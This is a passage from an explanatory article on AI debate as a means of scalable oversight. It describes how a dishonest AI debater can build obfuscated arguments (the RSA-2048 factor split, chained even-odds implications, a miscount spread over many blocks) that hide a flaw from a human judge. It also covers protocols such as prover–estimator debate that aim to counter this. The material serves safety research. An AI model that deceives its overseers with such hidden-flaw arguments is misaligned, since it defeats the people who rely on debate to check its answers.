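| 100 | 99% | 0% | 37% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 0% | 37% |

The conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, so when errors are independent, the last column is also the minimum probability that the conclusion is true.

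In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine report a partial converse that if an argument needs every one of its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as large as the sum of theirs, so the guarantee cannot be tightened for such arguments. In the lottery, each of the 1,000 premises has an uncertainty of 0.1%. Because exactly one ticket wins, exactly one premise is false, and the conclusion's uncertainty is the full sum, 100%. If each premise has a 1% chance of being false, an argument that needs 100 or more of them guarantees no minimum probability above zero for its conclusion.

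Errors can also coincide. If 100 premises, each 99% likely to be true, all depend on one witness who is either right about everything or wrong about everything, the probability that they are all true is 99%. The same 100 verdicts are therefore compatible with any probability from 0 to 99% that every premise is true. Someone judging one step might estimate its probability perfectly and still not know how its errors overlap with those of other steps, because that requires comparing steps. *Degradation in Probability Logic* describes a related effect in generalised forms of modus ponens and other inferences, where adding premises widens the range of probabilities that the conclusion may have.

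### What the bound requires of a judge

Adams's theorem applies only when the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false. Edgington contrasts two cases. In the first, Mary is 90% likely to get a higher mark than John, and John is 80% likely to get a higher mark than Sue, so Mary must be at least 70% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. In the second, Mary is 90% likely to beat John at tennis, and John is 80% likely to beat Sue. These figures set no minimum on Mary's chance of beating Sue, because Sue can beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue.

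A defeasible step like the tennis inference can be included in the sum if the judge also estimates how likely it is to fail. The probability that C is false is at most the probability that the premises are not all true, plus the probability that they are all true but C is false. So each such inference in an argument tree adds uncertainty to that of the leaves.

The probabilities must also be based on the same evidence. Edgington presents the rules as constraints on one person's degrees of belief at one time, while isolated judges may each see something different. Suppose one judge reads a witness's statement and is 99% sure that Smith was in Paris at noon on Monday. Another reads a hotel register and is 99% sure that Smith was in Rome then. Adding their uncertainties would make it at least 98% likely that Smith was in both cities at once. Either judge would have been less sure after seeing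 the other document. The participants in Ought's experiment saw different quotations from a film review and could have gone wrong in the same way.

Even with shared evidence, accepting every step in that experiment would not have guaranteed that the main claim was more likely true than false. In one of Ought's settings, a step passed if it was rated at 50%, and the trees had about four steps each. With just two steps at 50%, the guaranteed minimum probability of the main claim is already zero. Four steps would each have needed a probability above 87.5% to provide the guarantee.

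Judging each step "acceptable" therefore isn't enough to justify the conclusion. The judge has to report how probable each step is, and more precisely as the argument gets longer. For the conclusion to be guaranteed a probability of at least 90%, the uncertainties of the steps can add up to at most 10%. Split evenly, that is 0.5% per step for 20 steps and 0.001% per step for 10,000. For a tree with a million leaves, it is one in ten million per leaf, even if every inference is certain. A judge who rounds to whole percentages might report 100% for each of 200 steps whose real probability is 99.5%, although the conclusion could then have a probability of zero.

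People cannot estimate probabilities that finely. Edgington calls numerical degrees of belief a useful idealization and warns against relying on results that depend on small differences in the numbers. By that standard, a long argument that needs all its premises supports its conclusion poorly unless the premises are practically certain, like the steps of a computer-checked proof. The theory of debate addresses this sensitivity by requiring stability, which limits how much small changes in the subclaims' probabilities can change the main claim's probability.

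Adams and Levine's own remedy is redundancy. They imagine a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they are Democrats, and each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The sum rule gives no guarantee that all 629 answers are right, and if errors are independent, the chance that they all are is about 0.2%. The conclusion that at least 600 of the 1,000 are Democrats is much safer, because it fails only if 30 or more of the 629 answers are wrong. On average about 6.3 will be wrong, so the chance of 30 or more is at most 6.3/30, or 21%. The conclusion is therefore at least 79% likely however the errors are related, and practically certain if they are independent.

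Adams and Levine call an inference "deceptively deductive" when it looks like pure logic but is justified only if errors are independent. In a telephone survey, someone who sees only one answer cannot check that assumption. Ten interviewers who each misheard a few people are less dangerous than one who filled in a page of answers without calling anyone, though each answer may look equally reliable.

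## Arguments with one flaw that neither debater can find

In the lottery, nobody can name the false premise before the draw. An argument about settled facts can have the same form if finding its false step takes more computation than anyone has. Barnes and Christiano described such obfuscated arguments in December 2020, after encountering them in their physics debates. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and therefore that the argument contains a flaw, but neither can locate it. The honest debater has to guess which step to challenge, usually picks a true one, and loses when the judge rightly accepts that step.

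### A number that nobody has factored

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Its makers never published the primes, and nobody else has found them. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters can know that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself. The dishonest debater denies it:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
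2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.
3. Therefore RSA-2048 has no prime factors.

The debater picks an X that makes the two lines equally likely to be true, as far as anyone can tell. At least one line is false, and both are false if X falls between the two primes. The smaller prime is below the square root of RSA-2048, so the debaters can limit the dispute to that range, where exactly one half contains a factor. An honest debater who could always tell which half contains it could factor RSA-2048 in about 1,024 halvings.

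Since the honest debater can't do that, each choice is a guess. Reaching a range small enough for the judge to check by division takes about a thousand guesses, and the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 2^1000. The judge finds no factor in the final range and rules for the dishonest debater, so the debate reaches the wrong result even though the verdict on that range is correct.

Here the judge has everything that bears on the step and judges it correctly, unlike the judge of Ought's film-review claims, who lacked evidence, and the judge of the iceberg debate, who lacked a definition. The debate fails because of which step it reached, so a better judge or more context would not change the result. Cross-examination doesn't help either, because a saved copy of the dishonest debater can't locate the flaw.

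The honest debater, in turn, argues that a certain test reports that RSA-2048 isn't prime, that a lemma L is true, and that L implies the test never errs when it reports this. The dishonest debater can reply, "I don't know which of your steps is wrong, but one of them is." The honest debater says the same about the argument from X. A judge who checks one step will always find it correct in the honest argument and almost always in the dishonest one, so a single check provides very little evidence about which argument is sound.

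Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding a mistake in a proof about the test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The lack of a known mistake would then count in favour of the honest proof but not of the argument from X. A reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof. The problem is worse when both arguments are long and look alike, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

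### Four leaves, one of them false

Barnes and Christiano also give a purely logical way to hide a flaw. To argue for a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can settle. The debater then claims "A" and "A implies F", which together give F by modus ponens. In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. So the second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false.

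The debater then defends each claim with a fresh even-odds statement, B for the first and C for the second:

- **A**, because
  - (1.1) B ⇒ A
  - (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- **A ⇒ F**, because
  - (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
  - (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Each pair yields the claim above it by modus ponens again, so every inference in the tree is valid. There are four cases:

| Case | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
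| A true, C true | True | True | **False** | True |
| A true, C false | True | True | True | **False** |
| A false, B true | **False** | True | True | True |
| A false, B false | True | **False** | True | True |

In the first row, A makes both 1.1 and 1.2 true, because an implication with a true conclusion is true. "A ⇒ F" is false, since A is true and F is false. With C true, 2.1 has a true premise and a false conclusion, so it is false. Leaf 2.2 has that false conclusion as its premise, so it is true. The other rows work the same way, and each has exactly one false leaf. If A, B and C are independent, each row has probability 1/4, so the false leaf is equally likely to be any of the four.

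The splitting can continue to any depth. To defend any claim P, the debater picks a new even-odds statement D and offers "D ⇒ P" and "(D ⇒ P) ⇒ P". Both are true if P is true, but if P is false, exactly one is false, and D determines which. So if the original claim is false, exactly one of the 2^d leaves at depth d is false, and a leaf chosen at random is false with probability 1/2^d. At depth 20, that is less than one in a million.

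An honest debater who reports the right probability for every leaf still can't win by pointing to a single leaf. At depth 2 each leaf has an uncertainty of 1/4, and the four add up to 1, the least that Adams's bound allows when the conclusion is certainly false. At depth 20 the uncertainties still add up to 1, but each is too small for a judge to notice.

The later debate rules at least let an honest debater describe the situation. Saying that A and "A ⇒ F" are each 50% likely would suggest a 25% chance that both are true, but they can't both be true. Barnes and Christiano therefore have debaters answer each of an opponent's questions on the assumption that the opponent's earlier answers were right. The honest debater can then say that A is 50% likely and that "A ⇒ F" is 0% likely if A is true. These probabilities are correct, but they don't reveal which claim is false.

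The construction's formulas get longer at every level, so the leaves are no easier to check than the claims above them. This is a weakness in practice, because a debater who wants to fool a real judge needs subclaims that become simpler.

### A wrong total spread over many counts

A counting problem meets that requirement. Barnes and colleagues described it earlier in 2020, in their account of the 2019 debates. The debaters can count something exactly in a small block of numbers, but for larger blocks they have only an estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low. They also happen to know the exact total for one very large block.

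Suppose this stretch has 1,024 blocks and contains 50,000 primes, and the dishonest debater claims 50,008. The dishonest debater estimates 25,310 for the first half and 24,690 for the second. These add up to 50,000, 8 short of the claim, so the dishonest debater adds 4 to each and claims 25,314 and 24,694. The honest debater knows the total is wrong. But both halves are close to the estimates, and the honest debater can't tell which is further from the truth.

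The excess in each piece is about 4 after one split, 2 after two and 1 after three. After that, most pieces contain no error. If the 8 extra primes end up in 8 different blocks, an honest debater who chooses at random each time reaches one of them in 1 debate out of 128. In the other 127, the judge counts the primes in a block and finds that the dishonest debater's figure is right. More generally, each random choice discards about half of the remaining errors. If the argument begins with k errors and has many more than log₂ k levels, the honest debater will probably find none.

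Barnes and colleagues also report a case from the physics debates, in which Beth Barnes played both sides. The question was which of two pipes would squirt water further. Barnes was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side appealed to Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to give one pipe a higher pressure, which should make it squirt water further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

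To find the perpetual motion argument simpler and more convincing, the judge would have to weigh one whole argument against another. Recursive debate was meant to spare judges this task because they do it badly in subjects they don't understand.

### What the physics trees looked like

By the end of 2020 the team had a general method for building such arguments in ordinary language:

1. Start with the answer to be defended, whether or not it is true.
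2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would help to establish the answer if one could assume it, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Repeat for each new claim.

Like the even odds in the logical construction, the 50% in step 2 makes the subclaim and the inference drawn from it equally suspect. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many useful false assumptions that the wrong answer is easy to support.

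Barnes and Christiano write that, as far as they could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying. They published three of the resulting trees, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At every early branch it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without examining every node.

Honest arguments looked much the same. Two honest trees drawn up for comparison already had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. A dishonest critic doesn't need to doubt any step more than that to dispute the conclusion, because thirty independent steps that are each 96% likely have only a 29% chance of all being true.

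When the debaters disagree this little, the judge must be very confident to favour the honest one. Suppose the honest debater gives a leaf a probability of 99.9% and the dishonest one gives it 96%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the honest debater gets the better expected score only if the judge thinks the leaf is at least 98.9% likely. Barnes and Christiano report that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, and they think this is probably too much to ask.

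Another honest tree, for a puzzle about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes when only one branch had reached a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost if the debate had gone to one of those nodes, because whoever drew up the tree had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages could be quoted. That part of the argument needed rebuilding around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and the buoyancy of both water and air. An honest debater can therefore lose at a leaf despite being right about the physics.

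These trees show that people can build obfuscated arguments about ordinary physics, but not how often such arguments would beat a capable opponent. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw in the ball-on-a-string argument, the team replied that it hadn't tested this systematically. It added that people may not be naturally good at building obfuscated arguments and that AI systems might be better.

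### Calling the argument suspicious

An expert may sense that an argument was built to hide something, because obfuscated arguments are long, depend on every step being correct, and rarely resemble the reasoning that would lead anyone to the conclusion. But honest arguments can have these features too, since an honest debater may reach an answer through trained intuition and then have to justify it in steps that a layperson can follow.

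The reader who asked about the ball on a string suggested a new debate about whether the argument is of this type. The team agreed this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would be enough. The honest debater may have no reason to give except that they have solved many physics problems and feel that this approach makes things messy. This feeling can be good evidence, but it comes from patterns in past cases and can't be broken down into steps that a judge can check. An obfuscated argument succeeds even against an expert who finds it suspicious, as long as the expert can't explain why to the judge.

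*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a way to test the suspicion. The honest debater secretly picks two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the dishonest debater whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The honest debater knows the primes, so it can check the answer. If the copy is wrong, it evidently can't answer such questions, and its claims about RSA-2048 deserve no trust.

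The planted problem has to look like the ones in the debate, or the copy will recognise it and admit ignorance. A reader objected that the copy could say "I don't know" even if the problems looked alike. The reply was that frequent ignorance about similar problems should count against the debater, but only if the problems are known to be about equally hard, and nobody had found a useful way to formalise that.

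Some problems can't be planted. A cryptographic hash function scrambles any text into an unpredictable number. Finding an addition to a given text that makes the function produce a fixed target number takes an enormous amount of trial and error, and so does creating a new text together with an addition that works. If the target can vary, planting is easy, because one can choose the text and the addition first and then use the resulting number as the target. The post gives no general rule for which problems can be planted.

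Obfuscation may also be harder outside mathematics. One suggestion in the same discussion is that an error can be spread thinly over many steps only in special circumstances, which researchers might learn to recognise. In many tasks, such as finding the best option, an opponent who works a little longer finds a slightly better answer and can point to it. Factoring is unusual because a search finds nothing until it finds a factor.

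### Checking steps at random

If the honest debater can't tell which step is false, the judge might check several at random. For an argument with a million leaves and one flaw, a thousand random checks find the flaw 0.1% of the time. Random checking works much better when a false conclusion requires many false steps.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a question support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and a debater says 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the debater has misreported at least 17. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false report. But if the debater says 50 papers support the claim, a single false report is enough to reverse the result, and the opponent may have to check all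 50 to find it.

They measure this fragility with a number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity. Call a set of subclaims critical if reversing the debater's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. The opponent gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1, and makes the total as small as possible:

ρ = min Σ tᵢ

The opponent then picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the conclusion is false, the wrong answers form a critical set, so their weights add up to at least 1 and the opponent picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The value of ρ is about 4 for the claim about 66 papers, and q for a claim that needs all q of its subclaims.

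Over d levels of splitting, the chance of reaching a false leaf is at least 1/ρ^d. With five levels, 99 subclaims per node and ρ = 4, the tree has about 9.5 billion leaves, but each debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a false one. About 3,000 repetitions would probably catch the lie. If each node has two subclaims and both are required, ρ is 2 and the chance is 1/2^d, as in the logical construction.

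Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. The result holds even if the opponent is honest and the whole tree is visible, as long as each leaf poses a different question. For any checker that asks m questions, some other set of human answers would reverse the truth of the main claim but change the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. A checker that must be right at least 90% of the time in both situations therefore needs at least 0.8ρ^d questions. For a 20-level tree with two required subclaims at each node, that is about 840,000 questions. The count includes questions that the opponent has to answer privately to find the flaw, so letting the judge ask fewer only moves the work to the opponent.

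Their protocol bans fragile arguments. If the opponent shows that ρ is above an agreed limit, the debater who proposed the split loses at once. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable, since an argument made of fuzzy human judgements shouldn't depend on every one of them being right. Chen and colleagues justify their robustness requirement similarly. But the ban also rules out honest arguments that are fragile, as the honest physics trees apparently were. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification that is either small enough or robust enough to check at random. If they are right, banning fragile arguments protects the judge but leaves those decisions unsupervised.

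### Writing the argument out in full

Anyone who examines every step of an obfuscated argument can see its flaw. A reader proposed that each debater first write out a complete argument in language the judge can understand, and that the opponent then quote any passage that is false or unsupported. The team agreed that this works and thought it close to how people would run debates in practice. But it only works for arguments short enough for the debaters to write down and search, and recursive debate was supposed to handle much longer ones. According to Buhl and colleagues, expanding the whole debate would expose the flaw, but there may not be enough computation to do it.

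In an example adapted from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which uses a learned shortcut that takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. Explaining the whole argument takes a million steps. Recursion is meant to reduce this to 2,000, the original 1,000 plus another 1,000 to explain the one step that the opponent disputes. But if the opponent knows that some step is wrong and can't tell which, every step needs explaining, so the total is again a million.

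In complexity terms, this reduces what debate can establish. If the debaters have unlimited computation, ordinary debate reaches PSPACE and cross-examination extends it to NEXP. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This class contains the problems for which a polynomial-length proof can convince a judge who checks it in polynomial time. It is much like NP, except that the judge may make random choices and accept a small chance of error. A judge with enough computation for such a check doesn't need recursion, because both debaters can write out their proofs and a model trained to imitate human judgement can go through them step by step.

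The team had expected debaters to have limited computing power. It had hoped that an AI system's own concepts would help it find the false step in an argument too long to write out, without examining the other steps. But those concepts may not help if someone else has deliberately structured the argument differently. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can, in a reasonable time, write an argument that establishes that confidence in steps a layperson can verify.

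## Prover–estimator debate: probabilities in place of challenges

A debater can win with an obfuscated argument because the opponent has to locate the flaw and can't. In prover–estimator debate, the opponent only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, so it can express doubt about an argument without knowing which step is wrong. Unlike doubly-efficient debate, this method doesn't require anyone to write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced it in 2025, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, and corrected an error in its central definition in July 2026.

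### How a debate runs

The two debaters have different jobs. The prover argues for an answer, and the estimator assigns probabilities.

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the answers to the earlier ones.
4. A program draws a random answer, true or false, for each subclaim according to these probabilities, and works out whether the claim above would then hold.
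5. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it says is wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the next claim.
6. After d levels of splitting, a person rules on the claim that is left.

In each round the prover earns an amount proportional to

s × (v − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability for the current claim. The prover sets s to +1 if it says p is too low, −1 if it says p is too high, and 0 if it accepts p. The value v is 1 if the claim holds under the random draw and 0 if it doesn't. In the last round, v is the human verdict. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and later rounds count for more than earlier ones. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw at the estimator's first probability matches its answer.

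The draw in step 4 tests whether the estimator contradicts itself. If the estimator gives a claim a probability of 20%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 70%, a prover who says that 20% is too low will gain on average.

In older debates, whoever defended the last claim won if the judge ruled it true. In prover–estimator debate, the prover gains almost nothing from that verdict if the estimator had already given the claim a probability of 99%.

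### Ten parts and one bug

Suppose a program has a bug in exactly one of its ten parts. Both debaters know from its failed tests that there is a bug, but neither can tell which part contains it. The prover claims that the program is correct and offers ten subclaims, each that a different part is sound.

The estimator gives the main claim 0%. Each part, taken alone, is 90% likely to be sound. But if the estimator treated the ten parts as independent, its figures would imply a 35% chance that the whole program is sound, and the prover could profit from the conflict with 0%. The estimator avoids this by making each figure depend on the earlier answers:

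| Part | Probability that it is sound if all earlier parts are | Overall probability that it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 90% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 90% |
| 9 | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 90% |

Once the draw has made one part faulty, the estimator gives every later part a 100% probability of being correct. Every draw therefore contains exactly one faulty part, which is consistent with the estimate of 0% for the whole program.

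The prover now picks part 4 and says that 90% is too low. If a person could check part 4 directly, they would find it sound nine times in ten. The prover would gain 0.1 each of those times and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The average is also zero if the prover says that 90% is too high. If the prover instead splits part 4 into ten lines, the estimator gives each line a 1% chance of containing the bug, so the prover gains only 0.01 by picking a sound line.

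This works only because the prover doesn't know where the bug is either. A prover who knew could choose the faulty part, say that 90% is too high, and gain 0.9. A reader raised this case in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the method. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two debaters have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as when both are copies of one model. Irving added that the result would not hold if the prover were a stronger or very different model. In the formal version, the estimator can also consult copies of the prover while working out its probabilities.

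### Why the prover loses its context at the end

The debate ends with a claim about a few details of a long argument that nobody has written out. The prover has to supply those details so that the person can check them. For this step, the protocol shows the prover only the original question and which details to supply, not how the debate reached them.

In the earlier example of a map with 2^100 countries, a prover who knew which border was in dispute could recolour a country to make that border look fine. Every border could then pass even though no single colouring satisfied them all. Removing the context prevents this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need to remove it because their proof requires all the prover's bottom-level answers to come from one consistent argument.

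Cross-examination withholds context from a copy of a debater for the same reason. But prover–estimator debate withholds context only for the details at the bottom, and the prover sees the debate when writing each new set of subclaims. The prover can therefore still shift the meaning of a term between subclaims. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine the two methods.

### How far an error can spread

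An estimator can also be dishonest by doubting a true claim. To keep its probabilities consistent, it must also doubt the subclaims, and the honest prover can challenge one of those doubts. The prover's gain depends on how large these doubts have to be, which stability measures. An argument is stable with constant ρ if, whenever the estimator's overall probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, the probability these estimates imply for the main claim is within ρε of the truth. Stability is the same quantity as the fractional block sensitivity that Li and colleagues use to measure how fragile an argument is.

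Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most studies support it, with a constant of 4. The constant is about the same in the earlier case of 99 papers, where 66 support the claim and at least 17 of those must be wrong to change the result. Suppose the estimator wrongly gives each of the 66 a 1% chance of not supporting the claim. On average, 0.66 of them then come out wrong, so the chance that 17 or more do is at most 0.66/17, or about 3.9%. An error of one percentage point in every study therefore produces an error of at most about four points in the main claim, however the estimator links the studies.

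An argument that needs all its subclaims behaves very differently. Suppose q subclaims are all true and the estimator gives each a probability ε of being false. By the union bound, its estimate for the main claim can be off by as much as qε, and the error reaches qε if the estimator says that no two subclaims are ever false together. The constant is q. With ten required subclaims, an estimator can call a true claim certainly false while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, as the honest estimator did with the faulty program. An honest prover who knows that all ten are true can pick one and gain 0.1. If the estimator spreads its doubt this way at every level, the gain shrinks tenfold each time and is one in a million after six levels.

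A proof-like argument with six levels and ten subclaims per claim has a million leaves. The reward that separates honest from dishonest provers is then so small that developers would need at least a million debates to detect it, so debate has no advantage over checking every leaf. With six levels, 99 studies per claim and a constant of 4, the tree has almost a trillion leaves, but the guaranteed reward is 1/4^7, or about 1 in 16,000.

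### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem concerns honest provers. It has two conditions:

- The prover can correctly answer the main question and every subclaim it might have to defend.
- The argument is stable with constant ρ.

If each condition holds for all but a fraction γ of the questions, then an honest prover has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions, even if the estimator has unlimited computing power.

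A small example shows why the estimator doesn't benefit from lying. Suppose ρ is 4 and the debate has two levels of splitting. The starting payment is 1/64, and the three rounds have weights of 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The estimator gives a true main claim a probability of 60%, an error of 40 percentage points. To keep its later estimates consistent with this, it has to be wrong by at least 10 points about some subclaim, and by at least 2.5 points about one at the level below. The prover follows the largest error down, the person confirms the final claim, and the prover gains 0.025. The prover gains the same amount if the estimator starts telling the truth one round earlier (0.1 × 1/4) or two rounds earlier (0.4 × 1/16). Lying about the main claim reduced the expected starting payment by only about 0.006.

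The soundness theorem concerns all provers, including dishonest ones. Whatever strategy the prover follows, some estimator of limited size keeps its average reward to at most

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η can be as small as one likes if the estimator is large enough. A prover who always lies therefore earns about nothing. This theorem requires neither condition. If an argument is unstable, or if nobody can settle its subclaims, an honest prover may fail to earn its reward, but a dishonest one still can't profit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness and not for safety. They add that developers could tell from the prover's average reward whether training had worked.

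Together the theorems show that the prover does best by being honest when the estimator adapts to it. If each condition fails on at most a fraction ε of questions, the prover at any such equilibrium wrongly answers less than a fraction 5ε of them, provided both sides are close enough to their best play. This result is about averages and doesn't show that the outcome of a single debate reveals who was right. In the example of the faulty program, a dishonest prover comes out slightly ahead in nine debates out of ten.

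The size of the estimator is a serious limitation. The prover must be unable to tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth, though they don't have to be correct. The proof builds such an estimator by starting with a guess, finding a test by which the prover could exploit it, adjusting the probabilities, and repeating until no test works. Each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has, so the procedure cannot be run and shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The estimator also has to represent every combination of answers to the q subclaims, so the bound on its size grows exponentially with q. With nine studies, the bound contains a factor of about 134 million. With 99, the factor is at least 2^198, which makes the guarantee worthless. A trained model may find good probabilities with far less computation, but the theory does not prove this.

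### The error in the 2025 definition

The 2025 version defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim, given the answers to the earlier ones. The corrected version uses the marginal probability of each subclaim, which averages over the possible answers to the earlier ones.

Suppose a conclusion depends on 50 facts, each with two sources, and a fact is safe as long as one of its sources is right. That makes 100 subclaims, all of which we assume are true. Under the 2025 definition, every conditional probability may be wrong by less than one percentage point, whatever the earlier answers were. Even if the draw has made one source wrong, the estimator must therefore still give the other at least 99%. The chance that both sources fail is at most 0.01% for each fact, so the chance that this happens for at least one of the 50 facts is at most 0.5%. An error of one percentage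 point in the subclaims becomes an error of at most half a point in the conclusion, a constant of 1/2, which is what the 2025 theorem required.

But the estimator doesn't have to keep to that restriction. It can assign probabilities under which both sources for a fact are always wrong together, perhaps because one copied from the other. Each fact then fails 1% of the time. If the assigned probabilities also imply that no two facts ever fail together, the conclusion fails 50% of the time, even though each source still has an overall probability of 99%.

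| How the estimator links the sources | Overall probability of each source | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 99% | 99.5% |
| The two sources for a fact fail together, and no two facts do | 99% | 50% |

The estimate "if this source is wrong, so is the other" is far off, because both sources are right. But the honest prover can do little to exploit this error. Once the prover picks a source, the next round covers only that source, and the prover can challenge only the 99%. An argument could therefore pass the 2025 test while the estimator was wrong by 50 points about the conclusion and by one point about every subclaim. Under the corrected definition, this argument has a constant of 50.

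The correction also removes the older definition's most attractive feature, that errors shrink on the way up the tree. Brown-Cohen and Irving had described a stable argument as one where an estimator that assigns each subclaim a probability of 90% should assign the main claim about 95%. No argument can guarantee that, because all the subclaims might fail together in the same 10% of cases. In the corrected version, the best possible constant is 1, and errors usually grow.

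### Subclaims that stand or fall together

A judge who rates each of the 100 sources separately would give the same 100 verdicts in both rows of the table. The rows differ only in how the sources are related, which a judge cannot see by looking at one source at a time.

Barnes and Christiano dealt with part of this problem in 2020 by having debaters answer each question assuming the earlier answers were right. Prover–estimator debate uses the same idea, and the estimator needed it to avoid contradicting itself about the faulty program. After the correction, the estimator still reports how the subclaims depend on one another, but an argument counts as stable only if it can withstand any such report, true or false.

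In the protocol itself, the prover and estimator judge these links, so people don't have to. People may have to when somebody tries to make an argument more stable. The 2025 version proposed replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. Suppose five pieces of evidence each point to the right answer 90% of the time. If they are independent, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. If all five come from the same faulty instrument, it is right only 90% of the time. Independence also matters for the safety of this method, because without it the vote may give a different answer from the judgement it replaces. The protocol can't check independence, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person given three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

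The question is likely to arise often in AI-generated research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that people could combine individually correct results into overconfident assessments of safety. It also predicts that AI systems with shared weights and training data will produce more correlated work than people do. A post about the paper adds that debate and similar methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

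### The honest arguments it gives up

In the discussion of the 2025 summary, Beth Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In Barnes's view, a judge could always keep dishonest arguments from winning by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part was to let through honest arguments that look the same. Barnes read the 2025 definition as excluding any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but with a constant so large that the difference has little practical value.

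Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, asked why Barnes did not consider it a substantial advance that obfuscation now threatened only the method's usefulness. A method that fails by giving no answer is clearly better for a developer than one that rewards lies. How much better depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable cases from several independent lines of evidence.

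Barnes also suggested that a better protocol would need to detect a difference between the two arguments in the RSA-2048 dispute. Mathematicians have concepts that would let them quickly spot a false lemma in the honest proof, but they have no such shortcut for the claims about factors. Detecting this difference would make it possible to trust the proof without trusting the other argument.

Pfau proposed a test case that seems hard for any method based on independent evidence. The debaters can see a textbook's proof of theorem X but the judge can't, and the question is whether the proof uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can present a different, correct proof, so the honest one has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau could not say what independent evidence for that would look like.

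Stable arguments are easier to imagine for ordinary software. In the pull-request example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply many tests. The estimator may doubt that any one test shows much, but good coverage can still make it likely that the code works. If the prover has written tangled code that probably contains bugs, the estimator can give the prover's subclaims low probabilities without finding one.

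### Whether the final verdict is right

The guarantees also assume that people mostly rule correctly on the questions the protocol puts to them. Buhl and colleagues make this a key assumption of their safety case, and expect it to be among the hardest parts to support. People must judge accurately not just on ordinary questions but on subclaims that the prover has written and chosen to pursue. Charlie Steiner, a reader of the 2025 summary, imagined judges who find every negatively worded claim improbable. A prover could word its subclaims to exploit this bias. An estimator that gave the true probabilities would lose when the judge ruled, and one that predicted the judge's mistakes would contradict itself. Irving agreed that such a bias can cause harm before the choice of protocol matters, and *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* accordingly lists resistance to systematic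 error among the properties to be shown for the full computation. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. But people who judge well there may not do so elsewhere, and nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block types of claim that people tend to misjudge.

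### A first training test

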